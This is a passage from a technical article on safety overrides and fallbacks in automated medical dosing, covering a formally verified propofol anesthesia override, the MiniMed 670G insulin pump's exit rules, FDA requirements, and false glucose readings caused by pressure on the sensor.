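Researchers at the University of British Columbia designed an override for automated anesthesia and proved that it keeps drug levels within set limits if their model of the patient is correct. The override guards a conventional controller, but the proof does not depend on how that controller chooses its doses, so the override could also guard a learned one.

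Anesthesiologists infuse propofol into a vein to keep a patient unconscious. Electrodes on the forehead record the brain's electrical activity, and a monitor converts it into an index that runs from 100 in a fully awake patient toward 0 in a deep coma. The controller adjusts the infusion to hold the index at a target, usually 50, within a recommended range of 40 to 60. The British Columbia group uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which computes the infusion rate from the current gap between index and target, the gap accumulated over time, and the speed at which the index is changing.

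Too much or too little anesthetic can harm the patient within minutes. Too much propofol lowers blood pressure and can stop the patient's breathing. Overly deep anesthesia may also cause delirium after surgery, according to *Closed loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia* (2026), a research summary from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. If anesthesia is too light, the patient may move, release stress hormones or remember the operation. A patient who has also received a muscle relaxant may be awake and unable to show it.

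### Limits on a predicted concentration

Hospitals do not routinely measure propofol concentrations during surgery, so the software has to predict them from the infusion history, using a drug model fitted to the average patient. In *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*, van Heusden, West and colleagues limit the predicted effect-site concentration (the concentration where the drug acts in the brain) to between 1.5 and 8 mg/L.

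The lower limit does not guarantee unconsciousness, because patients have woken at propofol concentrations of about 1.6 mg/L after an infusion ended. Combined with remifentanil, an opioid painkiller, propofol at about 2.7 mg/L gives a 95 percent probability that the patient will not respond. The upper limit mainly reflects propofol's effect on the circulation.

The group tested its system on 45 adults having planned surgery, and the closed loop controlled the anesthesia in 42 of them. In a typical case, the patient was fully anesthetized after 2 minutes 35 seconds. One patient who became partly aroused during this period took 5 minutes 5 seconds, and the predicted concentration reached 8 mg/L. An upper limit reduces the risk of an overdose in such a patient.

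Another case shows how the lower limit can do harm. The predicted concentration fell to 1.5 mg/L while the index stayed below 40, so the patient was already more deeply anesthetized than intended. Holding the prediction at the limit would have required more propofol. This patient was clearing the drug more slowly than the model predicted, and the team lowered the limit to 1 mg/L.

Van Heusden and colleagues expect unusual patients to reach the limits, which they do not regard as hard clinical boundaries. When that happens, the anesthesiologist decides what to do.

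### The safe set and the override at its edge

A monitor that waits until the predicted concentration reaches 8 mg/L may act too late, because propofol already in the body will continue to reach the brain. To account for this, Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues calculate the viability kernel in *A Formally-Verified Safety System for Closed-Loop Anesthesia* (2017). This is the set of patient states from which at least one infusion schedule within the pump's range keeps every concentration within its limits until a chosen end time. With the same limits, the kernel is at least as large as the recoverable region in the previous section, because it allows any infusion the pump can deliver rather than only those chosen by one reserve controller.

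The patient's state consists of several predicted concentrations. *Benchmark Problem* (Gan, Dumont and Mitchell, 2014) describes a standard model with four: one each for the blood plasma, tissues that take up propofol quickly, tissues that take it up slowly, and the effect site. The kernel of such a model is hard to compute exactly, so engineers usually calculate a smaller set inside it. As a result, the override sometimes intervenes unnecessarily.

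While the patient's state is well inside the kernel, the PID controller is in charge. At the edge, the override picks the infusion rate *u* that minimizes:

⟨*l*, *Bu*⟩

Here *l* is the direction that leads most directly out of the safe set, *B* describes how the infusion changes the concentrations, and the bracketed term is how far the infusion pushes the patient in that direction. The expression is proportional to *u*, so its minimum is at one end of the pump's range. The pure override therefore has only two settings, zero and full rate, much like the twelve-rule insulin monitor's corrections.

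To avoid rapid switching, the software blends the two commands near the edge:

delivered rate = (1 − β) × controller's rate + β × override's rate

The override's weight β rises from 0 to 1 as the state approaches the edge. In one version, β = (α − *d*)/α, where *d* is the distance to the edge and α is the width of the blending zone. If α is 0.2 and *d* is 0.05, β is 0.75, so a controller command of 40 mg per minute blended with an override of zero becomes 10 mg per minute.

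### An illustrative example with one compartment

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the body acts as a single 20-liter container that eliminates 10 percent of its propofol per minute. The concentration *C* then changes by *u*/20 − 0.1*C* mg/L per minute, where *u* is the infusion rate in mg per minute. Holding *C* at 4 mg/L takes 8 mg per minute. The pump can deliver up to 100 mg per minute, and each change in the infusion rate takes 30 seconds to have an effect.

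The safe set depends on the drug already on its way as well as the present concentration:

| Infusion rate over the last 30 seconds (mg/min) | Highest concentration at which stopping the pump still respects the 8 mg/L limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 mg/L |
| 10 | 8.0 mg/L |
| 50 | 7.1 mg/L |
| 100 | 5.8 mg/L |

If the pump has been running at full rate, the override has to stop it at a concentration of 5.8 mg/L. The concentration then climbs to 8 mg/L over the next half minute and takes another 7 minutes to fall to 4 mg/L. If the override waited until the predicted concentration was 8 mg/L, the actual concentration would peak at about 10 mg/L.

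The lower edge is much closer to its limit. With the pump off, the override has to restart it when the concentration falls to 1.58 mg/L to keep it above 1.5 mg/L. At full rate, the pump brings the concentration back to 4 mg/L about a minute later. Propofol can be added faster than it can be removed, so the upper limit needs a larger margin.

Real propofol levels follow a more complicated curve. With the rate constants in Gan and colleagues' model for a 35-kilogram child, about three-quarters of the drug that initially leaves the plasma goes into other tissues. It later returns and slows the fall in the plasma level.

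### When the override holds the controller back

An override can also disturb the controller it guards by causing a problem called windup. Suppose the index is 65, and the controller commands 30 mg of propofol per minute but the override allows only 10. The index stays above target, so the accumulated gap between them keeps growing. Once the override ends, the controller could deliver a surge of propofol to compensate.

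The British Columbia group corrects it by adding (delivered rate − requested rate)/60 to the controller's accumulating term every second. In the example, the difference is −20 mg per minute, so the correction steadily lowers the term while the override is active.

Van Heusden and colleagues compared this simple method with a model-based one that mathematically guarantees that the system settles. In a simulated patient who cleared propofol slowly, the model-based method responded too weakly when surgery began to rouse the patient, while the simple method responded well. The guarantee depended on an accurate patient model, and the model did not match this patient. A learned controller that keeps track of earlier readings could have a form of windup too, so its designers would need to feed it the rate the pump delivered instead of the rate the controller requested.

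### What the proof covers

The 2017 proof covers every combination of states and infusion rates that the model permits. If the patient starts inside the computed set, the override can always choose an infusion rate that keeps the predicted concentrations within their limits, whatever the controller commands. The guarantee lasts until the chosen end time, which was 90 minutes in one calculation that Gan and colleagues describe. A longer operation would need a new calculation.

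The proof does not establish that the predictions match the actual drug concentration in the patient's body. *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* notes that all the models used to guide such infusions are imperfect and that a patient's handling of a drug can change significantly within a short time. Suppose the patient in the illustrative example eliminates 5 percent of the drug per minute instead of 10. An infusion of 16 mg per minute would hold the predicted concentration at 8 mg/L, so the override would detect no violation, but the true concentration would eventually reach 16 mg/L.

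If the infusion line leaks, the safety system overestimates how much drug the patient has received, just as a leak leads to an overestimate of insulin on board. The override may then restrict the infusion while the patient is waking up.

One remedy is to tighten the limits by the largest possible error. If the prediction can be off by 1 mg/L, the software can keep the predicted value below 7 mg/L so the true value stays below 8 mg/L. In *Output-Feedback Safety-Preserving Control*, Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2017) calculate how this error shrinks as measurements come in, which allows the limits to relax. They demonstrated the method on a simple mechanical system whose equations they knew exactly. Yousefi extended it in his 2018 thesis (*Safety-preserving control of systems with multiplicative model uncertainty*) to systems whose equations are uncertain, as in anesthesia.

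### Adding a limit on blood pressure

Keeping propofol below 8 mg/L does not protect every patient from low blood pressure. In an earlier study of 12 patients aged 70 to 85, propofol reached half of its maximum effect on blood pressure at about 2 mg/L, but reached half of its maximum effect on consciousness only above 7 mg/L. Adding an opioid greatly reduces the concentration needed for the effect on consciousness.

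In *A formalized safety system for closed-loop anesthesia with pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic constraints*, Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2019) added a limit on blood pressure to the proof. With this limit, simulated patients took longer to become anesthetized, especially those whose blood pressure was sensitive to propofol. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that some patients may need a separate drug to support blood pressure.

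The proof also needs to cover patients with different sensitivities. Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, used blood-pressure models of ten at-risk surgical patients. They calculated a safe set for each model and kept only the states common to all the sets. An override based on this shared set is safe for every modeled patient, but it limits the others to doses that are safe for the most sensitive one.

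To loosen the restriction, the software discards any model whose prediction differs from the measured drop in blood pressure by more than 17 percentage points. If one model predicts a 45 percent drop, another predicts 20 percent and the measured drop is 22 percent, the software discards the first model and recalculates the safe set. The software needs no extra test doses, and it keeps all the models if measurements are missing.

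They simulated the nine patients for whom they also had a model of propofol's effect on consciousness:

| Safety system | Permitted drop in blood pressure | Did patients become fully anesthetized? |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient's model known exactly | 30% or 40% | Not all |
| Each patient's model known exactly | 50% | All |
| Shared safe set | 50% | Only a minority |
| Shared safe set, with models discarded | 50% | All |

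The first row shows that the two goals cannot always both be met, even with perfect knowledge of the patient. The 50 percent limit is also loose. For a patient whose mean arterial pressure is normally 90 mmHg, the limit permits a fall to 45 mmHg, well below the 65 mmHg at which many clinicians would start treatment.

The guarantee also depends on the patient matching one of the models, which Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. Their simulated patients always matched one because they came from the same set. The 17-point threshold also came from these patients. The software can also make errors if something other than propofol raises blood pressure. If inserting a breathing tube reduced a 45 percent drop in blood pressure to 25 percent, the software would discard the correct model and allow more propofol than the patient could tolerate.

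### Results in 44 simulated patients

In *Safety Enforcement in Closed-Loop Anesthesia*, Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues used 44 simulated patients, derived from clinical data, to compare the override with two other ways of enforcing limits on drug concentrations and blood pressure. The reference governor keeps the PID controller but changes its target gradually. Model predictive control replaces the PID controller with one that includes the limits in its calculations.

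| Method | Average time to anesthetize the patient | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Verified override | 5.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| Reference governor | 7.1 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Model predictive control | 4.3 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

All three methods kept every patient within the limits. But a delay of 11.6 minutes can keep the anesthesiologist from securing the airway and the surgeon from starting on time. In some patients, the override also let the index rise above 60 again after they had become anesthetized, which risks awareness just as surgery begins. These patients were still within every safety limit because the limits covered drug levels and blood pressure, not consciousness.

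Two harder scenarios, based on the cases from the clinical study, exposed other problems. When a simulated patient reacted to a breathing tube, the override cut the infusion to zero and pushed the predicted concentration well away from the upper limit, further than the other methods did. In a patient with slow drug clearance, the override kept the infusion above the lower limit but made it oscillate rapidly. The reference governor did worse and overdosed this patient. It had lowered the target index at the limit, so when surgery raised the measured index, the gap between the two was much larger than usual and the controller infused too much.

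In published tests, the verified override has run only in simulation. The PID controller and the simpler limits on predicted concentration have been used on patients. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues report more than 100 clinical cases with the controller, some of which required treatment for low blood pressure. *Design and Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia System* (West, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) describes how the group combined a robust controller with a safety system.

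### Learned propofol controllers

By 2014, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning to train a controller in simulation and tested it on healthy volunteers, as they reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*. Volunteers are easier to anesthetize safely than surgical patients, who may be old or ill and who react to the operation. Later work, starting with Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown's *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used deep neural networks and went back to testing in simulation.

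Most recent controllers are still at the simulation stage, including all three reinforcement-learning controllers from 2023 to 2025 that *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists. One from 2025 delivered steadier doses than a PID controller, and another from the same year adjusted propofol and remifentanil together.

The safety measures on these policies are weaker than a verified safe set. The 2023 controller in the review learned under a constraint that keeps its doses close to clinicians' doses. This discourages extreme doses but does not limit how much drug builds up in the body. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes several systems for intensive care sedation that add veto rules to the learned policy, partly to control this buildup. Such rules can have gaps like those in the twelve-rule insulin monitor.

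*Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* reports a policy whose recommendations never violated its hard safety limits. The policy learned from existing patient records and has not yet been through a prospective trial, so this result does not establish that patients would have been safe.

Doctors are closer to using reinforcement learning as an adviser than to letting it control the pump. A trial listed on MedPath gives anesthesiologists continuous recommendations for propofol and remifentanil doses in adults aged 18 to 65. The anesthesiologist makes every final decision, and so acts as the safety monitor. The trial can show whether the advice is useful, but not how the policy would behave if it ran the pump, because the anesthesiologist can reject its worst recommendations. No reinforcement-learning policy appears to have run a propofol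 pump by itself during surgery.

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues note that engineers can add the verified override to any controller. However, a policy that also adjusts remifentanil would need a new safe set. Remifentanil reduces the amount of propofol a patient needs, so a propofol level that is adequate with a high remifentanil dose may be too low after the policy lowers that dose.

### Choosing a fallback

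Stopping the pump works much better against an overdose of propofol than against one of insulin, because the drug level falls within minutes instead of hours. But stopping a propofol pump also becomes dangerous much sooner, whereas an insulin pump can usually stop safely for two hours. In the illustrative example, a patient at 4 mg/L who receives no more propofol reaches 1.6 mg/L, the level associated with waking, after about 9 minutes.

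Neither stopping the infusion nor running it at full rate is therefore a suitable lasting fallback. A steady maintenance infusion is safer because it keeps the patient asleep while the anesthesiologist looks for the cause. In the example, a rate of 8 mg per minute holds the concentration at 4 mg/L. If the patient clears the drug at half the expected speed, the same rate eventually doubles the concentration to 8 mg/L, but this takes long enough for a clinician in the room to notice and lower the rate, whereas a person asleep at home with an insulin pump has no clinician present.

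The anesthesiologist can also do things the pump cannot, such as support the patient's breathing or give a drug that raises blood pressure. If blood pressure is low but the index is already near 60, cutting the propofol could wake the patient. The device would do better to keep the infusion steady and alert the anesthesiologist to treat the blood pressure.

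## Returning control to the patient when automation stops

The MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump from Medtronic, can exit automatic mode on its own and leave dosing to a patient who may be asleep. The FDA approved it on September 28, 2016 (*Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*), and in 2017 it became the first automated insulin delivery system on the market (*Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*).

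The pump has a conventional PID controller, the same type as in the anesthesia system, with an adjustment for insulin on board. In Medtronic's Auto Mode, the controller varies the basal rate to bring glucose to 120 mg/dL. Users still have to enter their meals, so engineers call this a hybrid closed loop. Time limits and data checks can override the controller. Like the monitors in earlier sections, they could also override a learned controller.

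### A constant rate for up to 90 minutes

Medtronic's *MiniMed 670G System User Guide* describes a two-stage fallback. In Safe Basal, the pump ignores current sensor readings and delivers insulin at a constant rate calculated from the patient's delivery history. If the problem lasts more than 90 minutes, the pump switches to Manual Mode and follows the basal schedule that the user programmed. Some problems take the pump straight to Manual Mode.

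| Condition | Pump changes to | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum automatic rate for 2.5 hours | Safe Basal | Enter a fingerstick glucose value |
| Maximum automatic rate for 4 hours | Safe Basal | Enter a fingerstick value |
| Sensor may be reading too low | Safe Basal | Enter a fingerstick value |
| Fingerstick value differs from the sensor by 35% or more | Safe Basal | Enter another value, or recalibrate the sensor |
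| No sensor data for more than 5 minutes | Safe Basal | Restore the signal or calibrate; nothing if brief interference clears |
| Safe Basal for 90 minutes | Manual Mode | Fix the cause and enter a fingerstick value |
| Sensor glucose at or above 300 mg/dL for 1 hour, or 250 for 3 hours | Manual Mode | Check the infusion set and ketones, treat the high, enter a fingerstick value |
| Suspension of delivery not cleared within 4 hours | Manual Mode | Resume delivery, wait for the pump to update insulin on board, enter a fingerstick value |
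| Most pump alarms | Manual Mode | Fix the cause and switch Auto Mode back on |

A long period at the minimum rate may mean that the sensor is reading too low and the patient is getting too little insulin. In that case, Safe Basal protects against ketoacidosis, much as the forced delivery in the older Paradigm Veo does. But if glucose really is low, Safe Basal restarts insulin at the wrong time. Suppose the minimum rate is zero and Safe Basal delivers 1 unit per hour to the patient from the earlier examples, whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit. After 90 minutes, the patient has received 1.5 units. Glucose is only about 14 mg/dL lower than it would have been with the pump at zero, but it will eventually be 75 mg/dL lower.

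If the pump runs at its maximum rate for a long time, the infusion set may have failed. The alert prompts the user to enter a fingerstick value, which can return the pump to automatic dosing. If the value is above 250 mg/dL, a second alert prompts the user to check the infusion set and test for ketones. A value of 220 mg/dL doesn't trigger the second alert, so a user could resume automatic dosing with a partly blocked set still in place.

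The high-glucose exit to Manual Mode can reduce insulin when the patient needs more. If one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the pump drops from an automatic rate of 2 units per hour to a programmed rate of 1, then each hour in Manual Mode delivers one unit less, which would have lowered glucose by 50 mg/dL. This makes no difference if the infusion set has failed completely, because no insulin is reaching the patient in either mode. But a sleeping patient who had underestimated a large meal would miss useful insulin unless they woke up and took a correction dose.

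### Fingersticks and alerts

To restart automation, the user needs a new fingerstick value and a working sensor with a reading between 40 and 400 mg/dL. The pump also has to finish any bolus or temporary basal rate. A status screen lists the requirements that haven't been met. After a complete reset, or a suspension of four hours or more, the pump takes another five hours to update its estimate of insulin on board. The delay is sensible because the controller would otherwise calculate doses from a wrong estimate.

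The sensor causes many of the interruptions. Users have to calibrate it with a fingerstick at least every 12 hours, and Medtronic recommends three or four calibrations a day. A new sensor needs its second calibration within six hours of the first. If a patient inserts one at 6 p.m. and it takes two hours to warm up, the first calibration is at 8 p.m. and the second is due by 2 a.m. A patient who sleeps through the alert will be in Safe Basal soon after 2 a.m. and in Manual Mode by about 3:35 a.m.

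Changing the sensor can end automation even when the user does everything correctly, because warm-up can take up to two hours and Safe Basal lasts only 90 minutes. The sensor works for up to seven days, so a user may face this at least once a week.

An unanswered alert repeats every 5 or 15 minutes, and some escalate to a siren after 10 minutes. Users can silence most glucose and sensor alerts for up to 24 hours, but not the alerts for an exit from Auto Mode or for sensor glucose at or below 50 mg/dL. A separate setting turns off the requests for a fingerstick value that accompany most switches to Safe Basal. A user who has turned off these requests to sleep may not learn of a problem until the 90 minutes are over and automation has stopped.

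### No low-glucose suspension after an exit

Like its predecessor, the 640G, the pump can also suspend insulin when glucose is low or when it predicts a low. Starting Auto Mode turns both features off because the controller takes over the task. They stay off after Auto Mode ends until the user turns them back on. A patient who relied on suspension can therefore have less protection after Auto Mode ends than before it started. FlorenceM, the Cambridge system, kept a low-glucose suspension in the pump for this situation.

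Suppose automation stops at 3:30 a.m. The sensor keeps working, but the pump starts a programmed rate of 1.2 units of insulin per hour in a patient who needs 1. If glucose was steady at 100 mg/dL, it will fall to about 85 by 7 a.m. and continue down to about 65 even if the patient corrects the rate at 7. Suspending insulin works best for slow falls like this.

The programmed rate may well be out of date because Auto Mode doesn't use it. A child's schedule can go unchanged for months while the child grows, and nobody notices until the pump exits Auto Mode. Safe Basal avoids this problem by using the recent delivery history, but it depends on that history being correct. Medtronic warns people not to start Auto Mode if they have practiced pressing the pump's buttons in the past three days, because the software could count the practice doses as real ones, which could make both the automatic doses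 and the Safe Basal rate wrong. Since the programmed rate and the Safe Basal rate can be wrong for different reasons, a device could compare them and ask the user to review the schedule when they differ greatly.

### How long patients stayed in automatic mode

*Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports a three-month trial in which 105 children aged 7 to 13 spent a median of 81 percent of the time in Auto Mode. Time in range rose from 56 to 65 percent, and no child had severe hypoglycemia. However, trial participants get more support than most patients, and three months is short for a device that people may wear for years.

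Experience in ordinary clinics was less favorable. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children, with an average age of 12, who started a hybrid closed-loop system with an "auto mode", probably the 670G. The main glucose analysis covered 52 of them. Average use changed as follows:

| Time since starting | Sensor in use | Automatic mode | Difference (points) |
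|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 85% | 78% | 7 |
| 3 months | 83% | 69% | 14 |
| 6 months | 79% | 63% | 16 |

At six months, automation was off for an average of almost nine hours a day. Less frequent sensor use accounts for 6 points of the 15-point decline in automation use, since automatic mode cannot run without a sensor. The other 9 points came from more time with the sensor in use but automation off.

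Three children stopped using automatic mode in the first three months, three more stopped by six months, and four stopped later, for a total of 10 of 71 (14 percent). If the averages count children who stopped as zeros, those children could explain much of the decline, since six zeros among 71 children would lower an average of 78 percent by almost 7 points. The standard deviation also grew from 21 to 34 points, so use varied more between children and the average describes few of them well.

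### Whether the exits were to blame

These percentages do not show how many exits there were. Nine hours a day without automation could come from one exit that lasts all night, several short ones, or a child who switches the feature off after school. An exit stops automatic adjustment, leaves low-glucose suspension off, and requires a fingerstick before automation can resume. This work plausibly wears people down and makes them stop using the system, but the decline in use cannot prove it.

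Prolonged high glucose ends Auto Mode, so glucose will tend to be higher around exits even if the exits do no harm. Simply comparing glucose in the two modes would therefore make automation look more beneficial than it is. Patients who often forget to calibrate may also forget mealtime insulin. They would spend less time in Auto Mode and have higher glucose, even if neither caused the other.

Poor glucose control at the start doesn't seem to explain why some patients stopped using the system. In the Australian clinics, glycated hemoglobin before starting the system was similar in children who stopped and those who continued. Only ten children stopped, however, so the comparison could have missed a considerable difference.

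Training might help, but the evidence is thin. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children and adolescents took a structured course as they switched from injections to the 670G. None dropped out in three months, and median sensor use was 92 percent. However, only three of the 71 Australian children had stopped by three months, so there was little room for improvement. About a fifth of the eligible patients had also declined the structured course, so those who took it may have been unusually motivated.

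A better test would record the reason for each exit, the time of day and how long the patient took to restart automation. Researchers could then randomly assign patients to different exit rules with the same controller. If patients with fewer forced exits also used automation for longer, forced exits would be a likely cause of shorter use.

### How later systems changed the rules

Medtronic discontinued the 670G in 2021. Its replacement, the 770G, used the same dosing algorithm and very similar rules. Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode* also lists the 90-minute limit, the high-glucose exit and the four-hour limit on suspensions for the 770G.

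The next model, the 780G, adds automatic correction boluses and an adjustable glucose target. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes FLAIR, a trial that compared the 780G's algorithm directly with the 670G's in adolescents and young adults. The newer system produced fewer alerts and more time in range, with similar time in hypoglycemia. This is better evidence than a comparison of separate studies, but the two systems also dosed insulin differently, so better glucose control could have reduced alerts even if the exit rules had stayed the same. The 780G can still leave automatic mode, and Medtronic's user guide has sections on exiting and returning to it.

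The Omnipod 5, a wearable pump with a built-in algorithm, requires less from the user when sensor data are missing. After 20 minutes without data, it switches to a limited mode that delivers no more than the programmed basal rate, according to an FDA summary reposted by Innolitics. It resumes full automation without user action when a valid glucose reading arrives.

The difference matters most at night. Suppose the sensor signal disappears at 1 a.m. and returns at 3, and the patient wakes at 7. The 670G enters Safe Basal just after 1:05 and Manual Mode at about 2:35, then stays there until the patient enters a fingerstick value at 7. From 3 to 7, the sensor works, but the pump neither adjusts insulin nor suspends it for low glucose. The Omnipod 5 enters its limited mode at 1:20 and returns to full automation at about 3.

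Automatic return is also risky because if the sensor comes back with a false reading, the Omnipod 5 will start dosing from it, whereas the 670G's fingerstick could reveal the error. Whether a manufacturer can safely drop the fingerstick depends on how reliable the sensor is. For a sensor with a good record, automatic return seems preferable, because a fallback that lasts all night also puts the patient at risk.

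### What the FDA requires and recommends

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) contains binding requirements for insulin-dosing software that connects to separate sensors and pumps. They took effect on December 13, 2019, when the agency granted a request from Tandem for its Control-IQ algorithm, and the agency published them in March 2022. The FDA calls such requirements special controls. Several of them concern what happens when automation fails:

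- The manufacturer must show that treatment stays safe when a connection to the sensor or pump drops out or returns.
- The software must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified limits.
- It must record its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, along with the user's responses to alarms.
- A study must show that the intended users can operate the device safely.

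The software may normally take glucose data only from sensors the FDA has cleared for this kind of use. The agency can also require manufacturers to collect data after the product goes on sale, to look for rare harms. The rule doesn't specify a fallback dose or a time limit. A manufacturer could choose the 670G's 90 minutes or the Omnipod 5's automatic return, as long as it could show that the choice was safe.

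The agency's advice on designing a fallback is more detailed, but manufacturers may use another approach. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers anesthesia machines and ventilators as well as insulin systems. It defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. A device that depends on the user's response should allow for how long the user takes to react, whether they can reach the controls and how much training they need. The device should never make it harder for the user to take over.

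One of the FDA's examples resembles Safe Basal. If the sensor disconnects, the device can continue treatment at a predetermined level while it alerts the user. It should then show how much drug it has delivered, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before automation resumes, it should prompt the user for relevant information about any treatment they gave in the meantime.

The FDA also warns that people can become less vigilant or lose skills when a machine does the work. This is a particular concern for someone who hasn't adjusted a basal rate for a year and suddenly has to do so at night. If the instructions rely on users to notice a danger and intervene, the agency wants test results showing that they can.

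### The 670G's fallback against these standards

The FDA approved the 670G three years before the special controls took effect and seven years before the guidance. The special controls probably would not have applied to it, because it was a complete system with its own sensor and pump. The comparison can still show which parts of its fallback would need to change in a new device.

| FDA requirement or recommendation | The 670G |
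|---|---|
| Tell users when the device is near its limits | Alerts after 2.5 hours at the minimum rate and 4 hours at the maximum |
| Explain the change of mode and how to fix the problem | Alerts and a status screen list what is missing |
| Allow for the user's reaction time | 90 minutes, by day or night |
| Keep treatment safe when a connection fails or returns | Constant rate, then the programmed schedule; no automatic suspension after the signal returns |
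| Ask about treatment given while automation was off | Requires a glucose value, but doesn't account for insulin from a syringe |

The pump notifies patients well. Its alerts at the rate limits closely match the FDA's example of a warning, a delivery rate that has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected. Ninety minutes is plenty of time for a patient who is awake to respond, but too short for one who sleeps through the alert. The obvious improvement would be to have the pump turn on low-glucose suspension whenever automation stops, provided the sensor works.

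The most dangerous gap is that Auto Mode does not count injected insulin, which patients often need when an infusion set fails. Suppose the example patient has a glucose level of 300 mg/dL, injects 3 units and replaces the set. The injection alone will eventually lower glucose to 150 mg/dL. The patient then enters a fingerstick value of 300 mg/dL to restart automation. The pump corrects to a target of 150 mg/dL, so if it uses the same 50 mg/dL per unit, it recommends another 3 units. Taking them would lower glucose by a further 150 mg/dL, which would be a medical emergency.

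Medtronic warns users to wait after an injection before they resume Auto Mode, and leaves the length of the wait to their doctor. An on-screen question about recent injections would be a much stronger safeguard than a warning in a manual of more than 350 pages. The software could then add the reported dose to its estimate of insulin on board or delay automation until the dose had worn off.

The idea of fallbacks predates the FDA's guidance. The 670G's manual already identifies the pump as a closed-loop device under IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard that much of the guidance relies on. The FDA now also recommends that clinical studies record what users do when a device enters a fallback mode. Such records from patients' homes would help show whether forced exits lead people to give up automation.

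### Updates and algorithms that adapt

Manufacturers keep changing these algorithms after approval. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* covers an update to the 780G that changed how it calculates automatic corrections and how it adapts to the user each day. The agency reviewed the update as a supplement to an existing approval. If the software recalculates a patient's settings by a fixed method, engineers can test that method in advance, unlike a network that retrains itself.

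The special controls require a way to update the software while keeping the device safe and effective. The FDA also recommends that the instructions explain how to check every mode and safety feature after an update. Neither document sets a test for a network that learns during use. The 2023 guidance explicitly leaves machine learning largely to discussions between the manufacturer and the agency, but it recommends that applications describe the network, how the manufacturer trained it and divided the data between training and testing, and whether those data represent the intended patients.

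Since February 2, 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for how manufacturers manage design and production. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, so the change is unlikely to alter what a fallback must do.

FDA still uses the 2019 classification. Under it, the agency cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm on December 3, 2025 (FDA, 2025) and Medtronic's predictive low-glucose suspension on February 3, 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). The Medtronic product consists only of software, and its alerts appear on a compatible pump or in a phone app. FDA can therefore review a safety monitor separately from the controller that adjusts insulin in automatic mode.

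Changing the controller can affect the fallback even if the two are reviewed separately. If an updated controller lowers insulin more aggressively, it may spend 2.5 hours at the minimum rate much more often. Under the 670G's rules, patients would then have more forced exits and more requests for fingersticks, although nobody had changed the fallback. A manufacturer would need to repeat the fallback tests with each new version of the controller, including nighttime tests with users who do not respond.

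## False readings and self-tests that trigger the wrong response

A patient who rolls onto a glucose sensor during sleep can cause a falsely low reading, and the suspension rule, working as designed, then stops insulin even though the patient's glucose is normal. A pump's self-tests can do similar harm when they stop insulin because of a fault that doesn't affect dosing. The commercial pumps in this section run conventional dosing algorithms or none at all, but a learned controller would depend on the same sensors and pump hardware.

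### From a pressed sensor to withheld insulin

Lying on a glucose sensor can reduce blood flow in the small vessels around it, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition*, a 2026 review. The sensor then shows a fall in glucose, called a compression low, that does not reflect glucose levels in the rest of the body. Bequette and colleagues report that excess pressure lasting 10 minutes or more makes the readings decline exponentially, and they rise steeply once the pressure ends.

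Suppose the patient from the earlier examples, who needs 1 unit of basal insulin per hour and whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, has a steady glucose of 130 mg/dL and lies on the sensor for an hour. The first three readings are 130, 112 and 98 mg/dL. A straight line through them falls by 3.2 mg/dL a minute and reaches about 1 mg/dL in 30 minutes. That is far below Basal-IQ's limit of 80, so the pump stops 10 minutes after the pressure begins. It restarts about 55 minutes later, when the readings rise. By then it has withheld 0.9 units, which will eventually raise glucose to about 175 mg/dL. If the patient doesn't move, the suspension can last the full two hours and eventually raise glucose to 230 mg/dL.

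A second danger comes when the pressure ends. Bequette and colleagues warn that a controller could mistake the steep rise in the sensor reading for a meal and deliver too much insulin. If it gave this patient 2 units after the hour on the sensor, glucose would end up at about 75 mg/dL instead of 175. The insulin withheld while the pump was off offsets part of the mistaken dose, but less is withheld when the pressure is shorter. After 20 minutes on the sensor, the pump would have been off for only about 15 minutes, and the same 2 units would take glucose to just above 40 mg/dL.

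Basal-IQ cannot make this second mistake because it never adds insulin. But Tandem's Control-IQ+ algorithm can give automatic boluses, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*. Any system that can add insulin needs protection against false rises in glucose readings as well as false falls.

*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a 2026 case report, describes this sequence in a child with a hybrid closed loop. Pressure on the sensor, and sometimes local cooling, produced falsely low readings. The system reduced or suspended insulin, and high glucose frequently followed. Several times, someone had to intervene to bring glucose back under control. The report only tentatively attributes the high glucose to the missing insulin. This single case shows that the sequence can recur in everyday use, but not how many patients it affects.

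### How well software recognizes a compression low

It is hard to say how often compression lows happen. *Continuous glucose monitoring in para cyclists*, a 2024 paper, calls them occasional and says nobody had studied the effect in sensors on the back of the upper arm, where many people now wear them.

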